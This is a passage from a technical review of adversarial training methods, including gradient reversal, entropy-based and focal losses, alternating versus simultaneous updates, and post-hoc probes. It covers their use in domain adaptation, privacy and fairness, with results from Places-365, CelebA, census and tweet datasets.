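They also tried CIFAR-100, a set of images in which 100 kinds of object form 20 groups of five. The main task was to recognise the group without revealing the exact kind. At a group accuracy of about 71%, the new classifier identified the exact kind for 15.4% of images after reversal and 16.9% after entropy training. Both are near the lowest possible value of about 14%, the accuracy of guessing among the five members of the identified group.

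The results at lower group accuracies can't show that entropy training hides more, even though it seems to do far better there. In one case, the group accuracy is 62% and the new classifier finds the exact kind for only 5.0% of images. Guessing a member of the predicted group would be right at least 12.4% of the time, so the new classifier must have missed information that the representation contained.

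Roy and Boddeti also argue from a toy game in which the feature extractor, the classifier and the main-task predictor have one weight each. In their plots, the weights circle the solution under the reversal objective but settle there under maximum entropy. The game is a very special case because every example has the same input, so the feature extractor has no information to hide.

Two studies of emotion recognition measured the effect on the main task. Li, Tu and colleagues tested on speakers absent from training. Average accuracy over four emotions was 57.5% without an adversary, 58.5% with reversal and 59.9% with maximum entropy. Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, repeated the comparison with a large pretrained speech model and a much stronger speaker classifier, and report 56.5%, 57.0% and 60.6%, in the same order.

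The second set of results is not good evidence for entropy training, because the paper's tables disagree with each other. The paper also lists an accuracy for each of ten splits of the data. For entropy training these average 59.6%, but the table gives their mean as 62.7%. The network without an adversary averages 59.2% on the same splits, so the real advantage of entropy training may be much smaller than in the headline figures. Both studies trained on the same recordings of ten speakers, and neither trained a post-hoc probe to recover the speaker.

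### Hiding a scene from a new classifier

Pittaluga and colleagues ran a much more thorough test of what survives. They wanted to share photographs in a form that hides one kind of scene, even from someone who has the feature extractor and can train a new classifier on its output.

The photographs came from Places-365, a large collection sorted by type of scene. Each task was to decide whether a photograph showed a particular kind of scene, such as an army base. Half the examples did, and the rest showed nine other kinds. The feature extractor turned a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 28 × 28 grid with three numbers at each position. In one experiment it was trained to hide army bases while keeping airport terminals recognisable, and in the other it was trained to do the reverse.

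The adversarial classifier trained alone for 5,000 iterations, then alternated with the feature extractor for 860,000 more. The classifier's learning rate stayed fixed, while the feature extractor's fell by 44% every 200,000 iterations. This let the classifier adapt increasingly fast relative to the feature extractor, which Pittaluga and colleagues found significantly affected how much a new classifier could recover.

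They then froze the feature extractor and trained new classifiers from scratch. They trained each one until its validation accuracy stopped rising, then continued at a tenth of the learning rate until it stopped rising again. For hidden scenes this often took 1 million to 4.5 million iterations. On the original photographs, all classifiers passed 90% accuracy within 20,000 iterations, so a researcher who also stopped training on the hidden scenes at that point could easily have concluded that they were well hidden.

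The table gives accuracy at detecting the hidden scene, where chance is 50%. The first two rows are for the adversarial classifier on validation images at the end of training, and the other rows are for new classifiers on test images.

| | Army base hidden | Airport terminal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| During training, flipped labels | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| During training, opposite of prediction | 52.1% | 53.6% |
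| New classifier, flipped labels | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| New classifier, opposite of prediction | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| New classifier, blurred photographs | 91.4% | 86.9% |
| New classifier, original photographs | 98.3% | 96.7% |

Flipped labels looked slightly better during training than targets set to the opposite of the classifier's prediction. But a new classifier recovered most of the information that flipped labels seemed to have erased, and for airport terminals they lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points more than simple blurring did. Using the opposite of the prediction lowered the new classifier's accuracy by a further 19 points in one experiment and 11 in the other.

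The two losses are identical whenever the classifier is right, so this gap must come from the examples it gets wrong. Flipped labels push those examples further away, while the other loss brings them back. The experiment is therefore good evidence that confident mistakes leave information behind, but not for the separate claim that typical examples need a larger gradient, because both losses give typical examples equally large gradients.

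The comparison has some gaps. Pittaluga and colleagues say that reversal was also insufficient but give no figures for it. They report how well their own method preserved the useful scene (91.6% for airport terminals and 95.6% for army bases) but not how well flipped labels did. If flipped labels preserved more of the image in general, that would explain part of the difference in leakage. Each result also seems to come from a single feature extractor.

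Even the better loss left accuracy well above chance. All these losses act through the current classifier, so they can't remove a clue that the classifier isn't using, and a photograph of an army base contains many clues. Leakage also increased when more kinds of scene had to stay recognisable. A new classifier detected hidden army bases 65.3% of the time when only airport terminals had to stay recognisable, 71.7% when alleys were added, and 80.7% when airfields were added too.

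### Representations that collapse to a constant

The safest way to hide a scene is to produce the same output for every photograph. Pittaluga and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring each output number to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across photographs, but training still often collapsed to a constant output.

The problem started in the middle layers of the feature extractor, which use ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer's weights shrink to zero, or the constants added to its results become very negative, the layer produces the same output for every input. No gradient then passes through it, so training can't repair the layer.

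Pittaluga and colleagues addressed this with a form of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They normalised each image position separately, after every convolutional layer, and removed the added constants. For images, batch normalisation usually computes the mean and variance over all photographs in the batch and all positions together. That would let the feature extractor meet the requirement with a pattern that varies between positions but is the same for every photograph.

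They tested four versions while hiding army bases:

| Normalisation in the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Every output violated the variance requirement |
| Standard, without added constants | 75% of outputs had no variance |
| Per position, with added constants | 90% of outputs had a variance below 0.5 |
| Per position, without added constants | The outputs met the requirement |

The last version remained stable in all the experiments. It guarantees that different photographs produce different outputs, but not that the differences are useful. When this was the only requirement, a new classifier detected army bases with 75.4% accuracy if the training had aimed to hide army bases, but only 63.9% if it had aimed to hide airfields. Training to hide airfields removed so much of the image that it hid army bases better than training to hide army bases did.

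### Confusing only similar classes

A uniform prediction may be the wrong target when there are many classes. In the CIFAR-100 task, the representation has to contain the information that an image shows a flower, but not whether it is a rose or a tulip. A classifier that gives roses and buses the same probability can't detect that the image shows a flower, so aiming for equal probabilities over all 100 classes conflicts with the main task.

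*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) addresses this with focal entropy. For each example, the method uses either the labels or a model's similarity scores to divide the classes into a small group of similar classes and a large group of the rest. The classifier should then be unable to choose between the members of each group. Klein and Nabi also split the representation into a part for the main task and a part that absorbs the private information, and discard the second part after training.

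The paper isn't consistent about the target. In the text, each group gets half of the total probability, so with five similar classes out of 100, each similar class would get 10%. The printed formula instead gives each of them 19%, or 95% for the group. Klein and Nabi also describe a simplified version, which they say is faster, that maximises the entropy within each group separately. In every version the prediction is the first argument of the divergence, as with maximum entropy, so the gradient also shrinks when the classifier is very confident.

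They compared focal with ordinary entropy in their own network. On CIFAR-100, a new classifier identified the exact kind for 16% of images with either loss, but accuracy on the main task, identifying the group, was 82% with focal entropy and 70% with ordinary entropy. At 82%, guessing a random member of the predicted group would already be right about 16% of the time, so the features apparently held little further information about the exact kind. They used five similar classes, the same number as in each of the dataset's groups, which may explain why the method suits this task so well.

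The second test used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The main task was to recognise attributes such as a smile, and the private information was the person's identity. Main-task accuracy was 90% with both losses, but a new classifier identified the person 6.1% of the time after training with ordinary entropy and less than 1% of the time with focal entropy. In the focal entropy case, doubling the size of the new classifier raised its accuracy only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

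The comparisons with other methods are less reliable, because Klein and Nabi copied those figures from other papers. For reversal on CIFAR-100, they list a main-task accuracy of 74% and a leakage of 80%. These match their row for a dataset of German bank customers, whereas Roy and Boddeti reported 71.3% and 15.4% for CIFAR-100. On datasets other than CIFAR-100 and CelebA, Klein and Nabi counted every class as similar. This makes focal entropy the same as ordinary entropy, so those results don't show whether focusing helps.

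### Any answer, as long as it is the same

A domain classifier is uninformative if its output is the same for both domains, even if that output isn't 0.5. In *Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias of a high energy physics event classifier*, Clavijo, Glaysher and colleagues (2020) used this fact to change the loss behind a reversal layer.

Clavijo and colleagues were looking for collisions that produce a Higgs boson and a pair of top quarks. These collisions are rare and resemble a much more common background. Physicists train networks to recognize them using simulated collisions, but different simulations of the background disagree, and a network can learn the peculiarities of one simulation. Clavijo and colleagues used one background simulation as the source and another as the target. They described each collision with 41 quantities, such as the angles between particles.

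With cross-entropy, they found that huge gradients came back whenever the domain classifier's output moved away from 0.5, and that their large λ made these even bigger. They therefore removed the conversion to probabilities and used the raw score y:

loss = −y for a source example, +y for a target example

The slope is now −1 or +1 whatever the score. The total is zero whenever the scores have the same average in both domains, even if that average isn't 0.5, so the feature extractor has more freedom. This is the Wasserstein critic's objective without the penalty that limits the critic's slope. Nothing keeps the scores from growing, which may be why the best λ was 0.00001, compared with 20 for cross-entropy.

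In the table, the ranking score is the probability that the network ranks a random signal collision above a random background one. The uncertainty is the relative difference between simulations in the purity of the selected collisions, when the network keeps half of the signal.

| | No adversary | Reversal with cross-entropy | Reversal with linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, source | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
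| Ranking score, target | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty from the simulation | 47% | 4% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from having an adversary at all. The linear loss adds only 0.004 to the ranking score on the target, though it reduces the remaining uncertainty considerably. The ranking scores are averages over about 200 training runs each, so they are more dependable than most of the results for other losses. With the linear loss, training also took about 400 passes through the data instead of 600, and λ could be up to 100 times larger without reducing performance.

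The new loss was less stable in one respect. In a series of 3,000 runs, sudden large spikes in the loss appeared in 1.6% of cases with the linear loss and 0.7% with cross-entropy. The method also needs the proportion of signal to be the same in both domains. A factor-of-two difference in the target introduced a bias of 1.4% in the ranking score, and physicists know this proportion only approximately in real collisions. Clavijo and colleagues used only simulated data and did not train a post-hoc probe. They checked that the network's final outputs agreed between the two simulations, which is enough for measuring a particle process but not for keeping information secret.

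## Balancing the classifier, the feature extractor and the main task

Most of the calculations so far follow a single step, or a series of steps against a frozen classifier. In real training, every change to the feature extractor alters what the adversarial classifier has to learn, and every change to the classifier alters the gradient that the feature extractor receives. The feature extractor also receives gradients from the main task. If these influences are out of balance, training can fail even when the loss gives each example a sensible gradient.

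### Circling the solution

The simplest model of the contest has one number on each side. Let x stand for the feature extractor and y for the classifier, and let

f(x, y) = xy

Training changes x to lower f and changes y to raise it. A Wasserstein critic leads to the same problem if its score is y times the representation and x is the difference between the source and target averages, because its objective is then exactly xy. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, where the averages match and the critic ignores the representation.

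The slope of f is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. Updating both at once with step size μ gives

x_new = x − μy

y_new = y + μx

If we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel:

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + μ²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + μ²). At μ = 0.1, the point circles the solution about once every 63 steps and ends each lap 37% further out. After 1,000 steps it is 145 times as far away as it started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but can't turn it inwards, because 1 + μ² is always greater than 1. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to explain why GAN training oscillates.

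A reversal layer makes simultaneous updates of this kind. One backward pass computes all the gradients from the same weights, and then every weight changes at once. The alternative is to update x first and use its new value for y:

x_new = x − μy

y_new = y + μx_new

Now x² + y² − μxy keeps the same value at every step. For μ below 2, the points that share a value form an ellipse, so the updates circle the solution without escaping or getting closer on average. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that alternating updates stay bounded and cycle, and illustrates this with 125 steps of size 0.5 from (35, 35). With the updates above, the distance from the solution starts at 49.5 and stays between 38 and 50. The same number of simultaneous steps would multiply that distance by more than a million.

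Gidel and colleagues also show that the average of all the points on the alternating path does approach the solution, at a rate of one over the number of steps. Averaging doesn't make the simultaneous updates converge, because their spiral grows faster than the average can cancel it.

Alternation also helps in less extreme games. In *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) study functions that curve upwards in x and downwards in y, which pulls both sides towards the solution. The difficulty of such a game depends on its condition number κ, roughly the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. Near the solution, the number of steps needed is proportional to κ with alternating updates and to κ² with simultaneous ones. For κ = 100, that means hundreds of steps instead of tens of thousands. In *Fundamental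 Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) prove that alternation is also faster when training starts far from the solution.

The reversal layer saves a backward pass at each step, but may need more steps as a result. It is unclear how many more, because these theorems don't cover the irregular loss surfaces of deep networks or the influence of a main task.

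### How large can the learning rate be?

A classifier trained with cross-entropy behaves better than the critic in the xy game. If its weight grows larger than the data justify, its loss rises. Near the solution, this adds a term to the game:

f(x, y) = xy − (c/2)y²

where c is larger when the representations within each domain are more spread out. The extra term acts as a brake on y. For small c, simultaneous updates now spiral inwards if μ is below c, and outwards if it is above.

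Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, derive a general version of this limit. They treat the label predictor, the feature extractor and the domain classifier as three players in a game. Their solution is a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can lower its own loss by a small change to its own weights. Close to such a point, the movement of the weights breaks down into separate modes, each described by a complex number a + ib. The mode shrinks at a rate of −a and rotates at a rate of b. For every mode that rotates faster than it shrinks, the learning rate has to satisfy

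μ < −2a / (b² − a²)

In ordinary training on a single loss, b is zero and this limit doesn't arise. In the xy game, a is zero and no learning rate is small enough. One of the paper's examples has modes with a = −3 and b ≈ 99, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, which is ten times too high. At that rate, the distance from the solution would grow by about 16% per step.)

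The spiral arises because gradient descent follows a curved path in straight steps, and each step ends slightly outside the curve. Acuna and colleagues therefore borrow Runge–Kutta solvers, which numerical analysts developed to follow curves more accurately. The simplest, called RK2, takes a trial step, computes the gradient again at the new point and then steps from the original point along the average of the two gradients:

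w_new = w − (μ/2) (v(w) + v(w − μv(w)))

Here w is the list of all the weights, and v is the gradient as it comes back through the reversal layer. Acuna and colleagues show that the limit disappears in an approximation that holds for small learning rates. In practice, the limit remains but is much higher. In the example with a = −3, it rises from about 0.0006 to 0.0067. In the xy game, RK2 still spirals outwards, but 1,000 steps at μ = 0.1 increase the distance by only 1.3%, while gradient descent increases it 145-fold.

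They tested the solver on VisDA-2017, where the source is rendered images of 3D models and the target is real photographs. Switching from gradient descent with momentum to RK2 raised the accuracy of the original domain-adversarial network from 71.7% to 73.8%. For a newer adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4% and peaked after 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500. Each RK2 iteration computes two gradients, so almost two thirds fewer iterations saved only about 30% of the computation.

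These are useful gains from changing only a few lines of code, but they may not come from the solver alone. The RK2 runs also used a higher learning rate, which they should tolerate according to the theory, and the run with the original method used a different batch size. The theory assumes that an equilibrium exists near the starting point, which Acuna and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check and may be false.

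### A classifier that is too weak or too strong

Besides stable updates, the feature extractor needs an informative gradient from the classifier. If the classifier is weak, the feature extractor may learn only to fool it, and the information can remain in a form that a better classifier would find. A strong classifier with a cross-entropy loss saturates and passes back almost no gradient. Kaloga and Kodrasi warn that domain-adversarial training is sensitive to the relative capacity of the two networks, and that a poor balance can make the model perform worse than it would with no adaptation.

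Researchers commonly give the classifier a higher learning rate, several updates for each update of the feature extractor, or a warm-up period before the reversed gradient takes effect. These methods all address a weak classifier, but they can also make it too strong.

#### Separate learning rates

The game with a brake shows why the two learning rates should differ. With a rate of μx for the feature extractor and μy for the classifier, the updates spiral inwards if μx is below c and μy is small enough that the classifier doesn't overshoot by itself. The table shows the long-run change in distance for c = 0.1.

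| Feature extractor's rate | Classifier's rate | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | +0.25% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.5% |

The last two rows swap the same two rates, and only the run with the slow feature extractor and the fast classifier converges. This advantage depends on the game curving in y but not in x. For games that curve in both, Zhang and colleagues note that separate rates don't improve the worst-case speed. The reversal weight λ multiplies μx, so raising λ can also make a stable run unstable.

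#### Several classifier steps

Suppose the classifier takes so many steps that it reaches its best value, y = x/c, before x changes. Substituting this into the game gives

f = x² / (2c)

This function is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at x = 0. The updates no longer rotate around the solution, and gradient descent on x converges to it if the learning rate is below 2c.

That argument holds only near the solution, where the classifier isn't confident. Further away, a cross-entropy classifier trained to its optimum also saturates. This fits the results in earlier sections, where five steps per update worked well for the Wasserstein critic but came with unstable training curves for a cross-entropy domain classifier.

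*Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) goes further by fitting a new linear domain classifier at the start of every epoch (a full pass through the data) or on every batch. A classifier refitted on every batch can't fall behind the feature extractor. But if the representation has more entries than the batch has examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the domains perfectly by chance. The method avoids the worst consequence of this because it uses the classifier's probabilities to weight the training examples and doesn't send the classifier's gradient back to the feature extractor.

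#### Classifier warm-up

Warm-up deals only with the random classifier at the start of training. *CD-RMOT-Bench* (2026), on tracking objects that match a written description, holds the reversal weight at its minimum for some epochs and then raises it along the usual curve. As with the original schedule, the classifier has to learn at full speed while the weight is small, but some recent designs slow it down. The updates in *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* (2025) multiply the classifier's own step by λ. *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026), on detecting elbow fractures, uses λ to scale both the domain loss and the gradient in the reversal layer. If both factors follow the same schedule, the feature extractor's reversed gradient is proportional to λ², so its weight after a tenth of training is 0.21 instead of 0.46.

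Too much warm-up can make the gradient vanish, as it did in Arjovsky and Bottou's experiments with a frozen generator.

#### Slowing the classifier down

When the classifier is too strong, slowing it down may work better. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) does this by changing the momentum term, which normally adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Negative momentum subtracts that fraction, which damps movement that continues in the same direction. In the xy game with alternating updates, training converges to the solution with a small negative momentum but moves away from it with any positive momentum.

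The paper also tests GANs with the saturating loss, which has the same form as a reversal layer's loss. Negative momentum for the classifier generally gave better images when the generator kept a positive momentum of 0.5. The paper attributes this to a slower classifier letting more gradient through to the generator.

So no single ratio of learning rates or steps is right for every loss and dataset, but there are signs that the classifier is too weak or too strong. It is too weak if it performs at chance but a new classifier trained on the same representations does well. It is too strong if it is nearly always right and the reversed gradient is close to zero.

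### When the main task helps the adversarial classifier

The feature extractor also receives the main task's gradient, which can counteract the reversed gradient. Suppose the feature extractor has two weights, the main loss has the gradient g = (3, 1), and the classifier's loss has the gradient h = (2, 0). Lowering the first weight reduces both losses, so learning the main task also makes the unwanted information easier to detect.

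With λ = 1, the layer turns h into (−2, 0), and the total gradient is (1, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights by −μ(1, 1), which changes the classifier's loss by −μ(1 × 2 + 1 × 0) = −2μ. The loss falls, so the step helps the classifier even though the reversal layer is working correctly.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, prevent this by removing the part of g that lies along h. Their gradient is

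g − (g · h / |h|²) h − αh

where α plays the role of the reversal weight. In the example, the removed part is (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1) − α(2, 0). The table gives the change in each loss for a small step, in multiples of μ.

| Method | Gradient | Main loss | Classifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task alone | (3, 1) | −10 | −6 |
| Reversal, λ = 1 | (1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| Reversal, λ = 2 | (−1, 1) | +2 | +2 |
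| Projection, α = 0.1 | (−0.2, 1) | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Projection, α = 1 | (−2, 1) | +5 | +4 |

With α = 0.1, the main task improves slowly while the information becomes harder to detect. With α = 1, hiding the information makes the main task worse. The formula shows that projection is the same as ordinary reversal with a weight of α + g · h / |h|². In this example, the weight is α + 1.5, but it changes at every step as the two gradients change.

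Projection can also be counterproductive, because it removes the part of g that changes the classifier's loss even when that part helps to hide the information by raising the loss. If g were (−3, 1), the main task's own step would raise the classifier's loss by 6μ. With projection and α = 0.1, the loss would rise by only 0.4μ.

#### Equalising errors on census records

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained a simple model to predict high earnings from census records, the task that Edwards and Storkey used. Their adversary predicts the person's sex from the model's output rather than from a hidden representation. It also receives the true income label, so the output helps it only if it contains information about sex that the label doesn't. The aim is equality of odds, which means that the model makes each kind of error at the same rate for both sexes.

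The table gives the percentage of low earners whom the model wrongly predicts to be high earners, and the reverse.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners misclassified | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners misclassified | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between the sexes are small enough to be due to chance, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the model became more equal mostly by making more mistakes. It missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly classed 193 more low-earning women as high earners, and it was barely better at identifying high-earning women.

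With a fixed α, training tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell raised α in proportion to the square root of the step number. They shrank the model's learning rate even faster to keep the model from diverging. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". They report no run without the projection, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Wang, Qinami and colleagues also used this projection in the version of reversal that lowered accuracy on their grey and colour images.

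#### Projecting only when the gradients conflict

In *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a method that avoids removing helpful gradients. They train networks to recognise actions from video and sound in settings absent from the training data. For each input, the method leaves the main gradient and the reversed gradient unchanged unless they point in opposing directions. If they do, it removes the conflicting part from the gradient of whichever objective is ahead, judging by the classifiers' confidence. It can therefore protect the main task at one step and the erasure at the next, whereas Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell always favour the erasure.

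Accuracy in new settings rose from 55.1% to 57.4% on a dataset of kitchen videos and from 61.9% to 64.9% on another. The best of six earlier balancing methods gained less than one percentage point on each. Projection accounts for only part of the gain, because the method tested also rescales the gradients for video and sound.

Removing the visible conflict between the gradients also doesn't guarantee better results on the target domain. *Locating and Mitigating Gradient Conflicts in Point Cloud Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared the combined training gradient of a 3D shape recognition model with the gradient that true target labels would have given. The two became less similar during training and sometimes pointed in opposing directions. The model's second objective was a self-supervised task rather than an adversary, but the same could happen with a reversal layer, since neither of its gradients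 uses target labels.

#### Why Adam can make the conflict worse

The optimiser can change the balance after the gradients have been added. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. It would treat the gradient (−0.2, 1) from the example as (−1, 1), so the main loss would rise by 2μ instead of falling by 0.4μ.

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, blames this rescaling of individual weights for poor results on simulated cosmic-ray showers. Adam performed three times worse on the target than momentum did, and its results varied more between runs. In the digit experiments by Acuna and colleagues, Adam was the least stable of the standard optimisers and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. That limit isn't directly comparable with the limits for gradient descent, because Adam's step size barely depends on the size of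 the gradient. Adam isn't always unsuitable, since Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell used it for both of their networks.

### Smoothing only the main task

Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, suggest another reason to avoid Adam. They found that Adam reached sharper minima of the main loss than plain gradient descent, meaning that small changes in the weights raised the loss more, and that it had higher error on the target. They also saw target accuracy become unstable in a run where the sharpness increased.

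Rangwani and colleagues' remedy is to apply sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for flat minima, to the main loss but not to the domain loss. They call this smooth domain-adversarial training, or SDAT. At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation finds the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most, computes the gradient at those changed weights, and uses it to update the original ones.

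The comparison of these options used Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in 65 classes, with artworks as the source and clip art as the target. The underlying method was CDAN, a variant of the domain-adversarial network in which the domain classifier also uses the label predictor's output.

| Loss smoothed | Accuracy on clip art |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.3% |
| Domain loss only | 51.0% |
| Main loss only | 55.7% |
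| Both | 54.9% |

Smoothing the domain loss made the domain classifier less accurate, so it estimated the distance between the domains less well. This is another case of the weak-classifier problem, and it lowered the score by more than three points. The comparison is unusually direct, but it covers only one pair of domains.

Over all twelve pairs, SDAT raised CDAN's average from 68.4% to 69.5% with a standard image network and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer. It also raised the original domain-adversarial network's average by 3.3 points over four pairs with a vision transformer. SDAT needs an extra gradient computation at each step, as RK2 does. Rangwani and colleagues found no automatic way to choose how large a weight change to consider.

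### When perfect invariance forces errors

Even if training produces a representation with exactly the same distribution in both domains, the model can still be wrong. Suppose 50 of every 100 chest X-rays show pneumonia at the source hospital, but only 10 do at the target hospital. Because the label predictor's inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, it must predict pneumonia equally often at both. If it makes no errors at the source, it predicts 50 cases per 100 X-rays at the target, and at least 40 of those predictions are wrong. If it predicts only 10 per 100, it misses at least 40 cases per 100 X-rays at the source. However often it predicts pneumonia, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40%.

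Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_representations)²

Each D is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains, measured on a scale where the largest divergence is 1. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the representations do. For the two hospitals with perfect invariance, it gives only 7%, compared with 40% from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues say that it isn't always the tightest possible bound. It is useful because it shows that closer matching raises the minimum error when the class proportions differ.

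Equal proportions don't guarantee success either. In another of their examples, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the upper half belongs to class 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the lower half belongs to class 1. Assigning every input between −0.5 and 1.5 to class 1 classifies both domains perfectly. But if the feature extractor adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, with class 1 in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any prediction that is right for one domain is then wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

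To look for the effect in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained the original domain-adversarial network on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. We would expect this from the theorem, but ordinary overfitting to the source could produce the same curve.

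#### Allowing for different proportions

The same problem arises in fairness. In the census test data, 30% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners. A representation that reveals nothing about sex would force the model to predict high earnings equally often for both, so its error rates for men and women would add up to at least 19%. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell avoid this by giving the adversary the true label, which lets the model predict high earnings more often for men as long as its errors are balanced between the sexes. This fix isn't available in domain adaptation, because the target labels are missing.

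Another option is to reweight the source examples. In the hospital example, domain-loss weights of 0.2 for source X-rays with pneumonia and 1.8 for those without it would bring pneumonia down to 10% of the weighted total. The domain classifier could no longer use the difference in proportions, so the reversed gradient would not train the feature extractor to hide it.

Kharuk develops this idea for measuring the energies of cosmic rays, which are numbers rather than classes. Physicists often want to measure the distribution of these energies, or spectrum. When the simulated and target spectra differed, ordinary adversarial training pulled the predicted spectrum towards the simulated one. Kharuk's method reweights the simulated events during training so that their spectrum matches the network's current estimate of the target's. This estimate can be wrong because the network is still being trained,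 so Kharuk proposes repeating the whole training with each new estimate as the starting assumption.

Choosing the strength of adaptation is also hard without target labels. Kharuk trains several networks from different random starting weights at each setting and chooses the setting where their predictions agree most closely. In every case tested, the result was within 25% of the best that could have been chosen using target labels. All the tests used a simplified simulated detector, and agreement between runs can't reveal an error shared by all of them.

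## Testing what remains, and removing it by projection

An adversarial classifier can perform at chance while a new classifier still finds the information, as the experiment with hidden army bases showed. Suppose a representation has two entries, and the adversarial classifier's score depends only on the first. If the feature extractor sets the first entry to zero and moves the same information to the second, the adversarial classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, but a new classifier that uses the second entry would be right every time. The adversarial classifier would also learn to use the second entry if the feature extractor stopped changing, but the feature extractor keeps changing throughout training.

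A post-hoc probe is a new classifier trained after the feature extractor is frozen, so it has time to fit features that no longer change. Comparing its accuracy with guessing and with the accuracy of a probe on the original representations shows how much of the information is still recoverable.

The result depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the entries. If class 1 consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class 0 of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns to give every point a probability of 0.5. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to multiply the two entries, which separates the classes perfectly.

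A probe's result also depends on the inputs. A probe with many weights can memorise its training examples, so only its accuracy on other examples counts. The information may also be harder to recover from inputs the feature extractor was trained on than from new ones, and someone trying to recover it will usually have new ones.

### Recovering race, gender and age from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used a gradient reversal layer to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's writer. The main task was to predict either the tweet's sentiment, labeled from emojis that the researchers then removed, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The race labels came from an automatic method based on the writer's location and choice of words, so the language of the tweets was bound to predict them well.

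Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers from both groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe had the same design as the adversarial classifier and used the same training and test tweets.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Main task accuracy, before → after reversal | Probe's accuracy, before → after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
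| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

The adversarial classifier ended within four points of 50% accuracy every time. For race in the sentiment task, it was 49.0% accurate, while the probe reached 56.0%. Reversal cut the probe's advantage over guessing by 59% in the first row but only 16% in the third.

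Overfitting doesn't explain the gap. When Elazar and Goldberg trained a probe on 90% of the original training tweets and tested it on the other 10%, it still did well, so the information had survived even in the tweets used for adversarial training. With 166,000 tweets not used in that training, the probe's accuracy for race rose to 59.7%.

They then tried to strengthen the adversary with a larger hidden layer, a larger λ, or several classifiers with different random starting weights. The table shows how far the probe's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points. The race column is for the sentiment task, and the other two are for mentions.

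| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One classifier, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 8,000 hidden units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| λ = 3 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Five classifiers | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Five classifiers gave the most consistent improvement but lowered main-task accuracy by three to five points compared with no adversary. With ten, the main task didn't train at all, and with λ = 5 the sentiment predictions stayed at chance. The other changes helped with some attributes but made others easier to recover. Some of these differences are probably random, since the table appears to give one run per setting.

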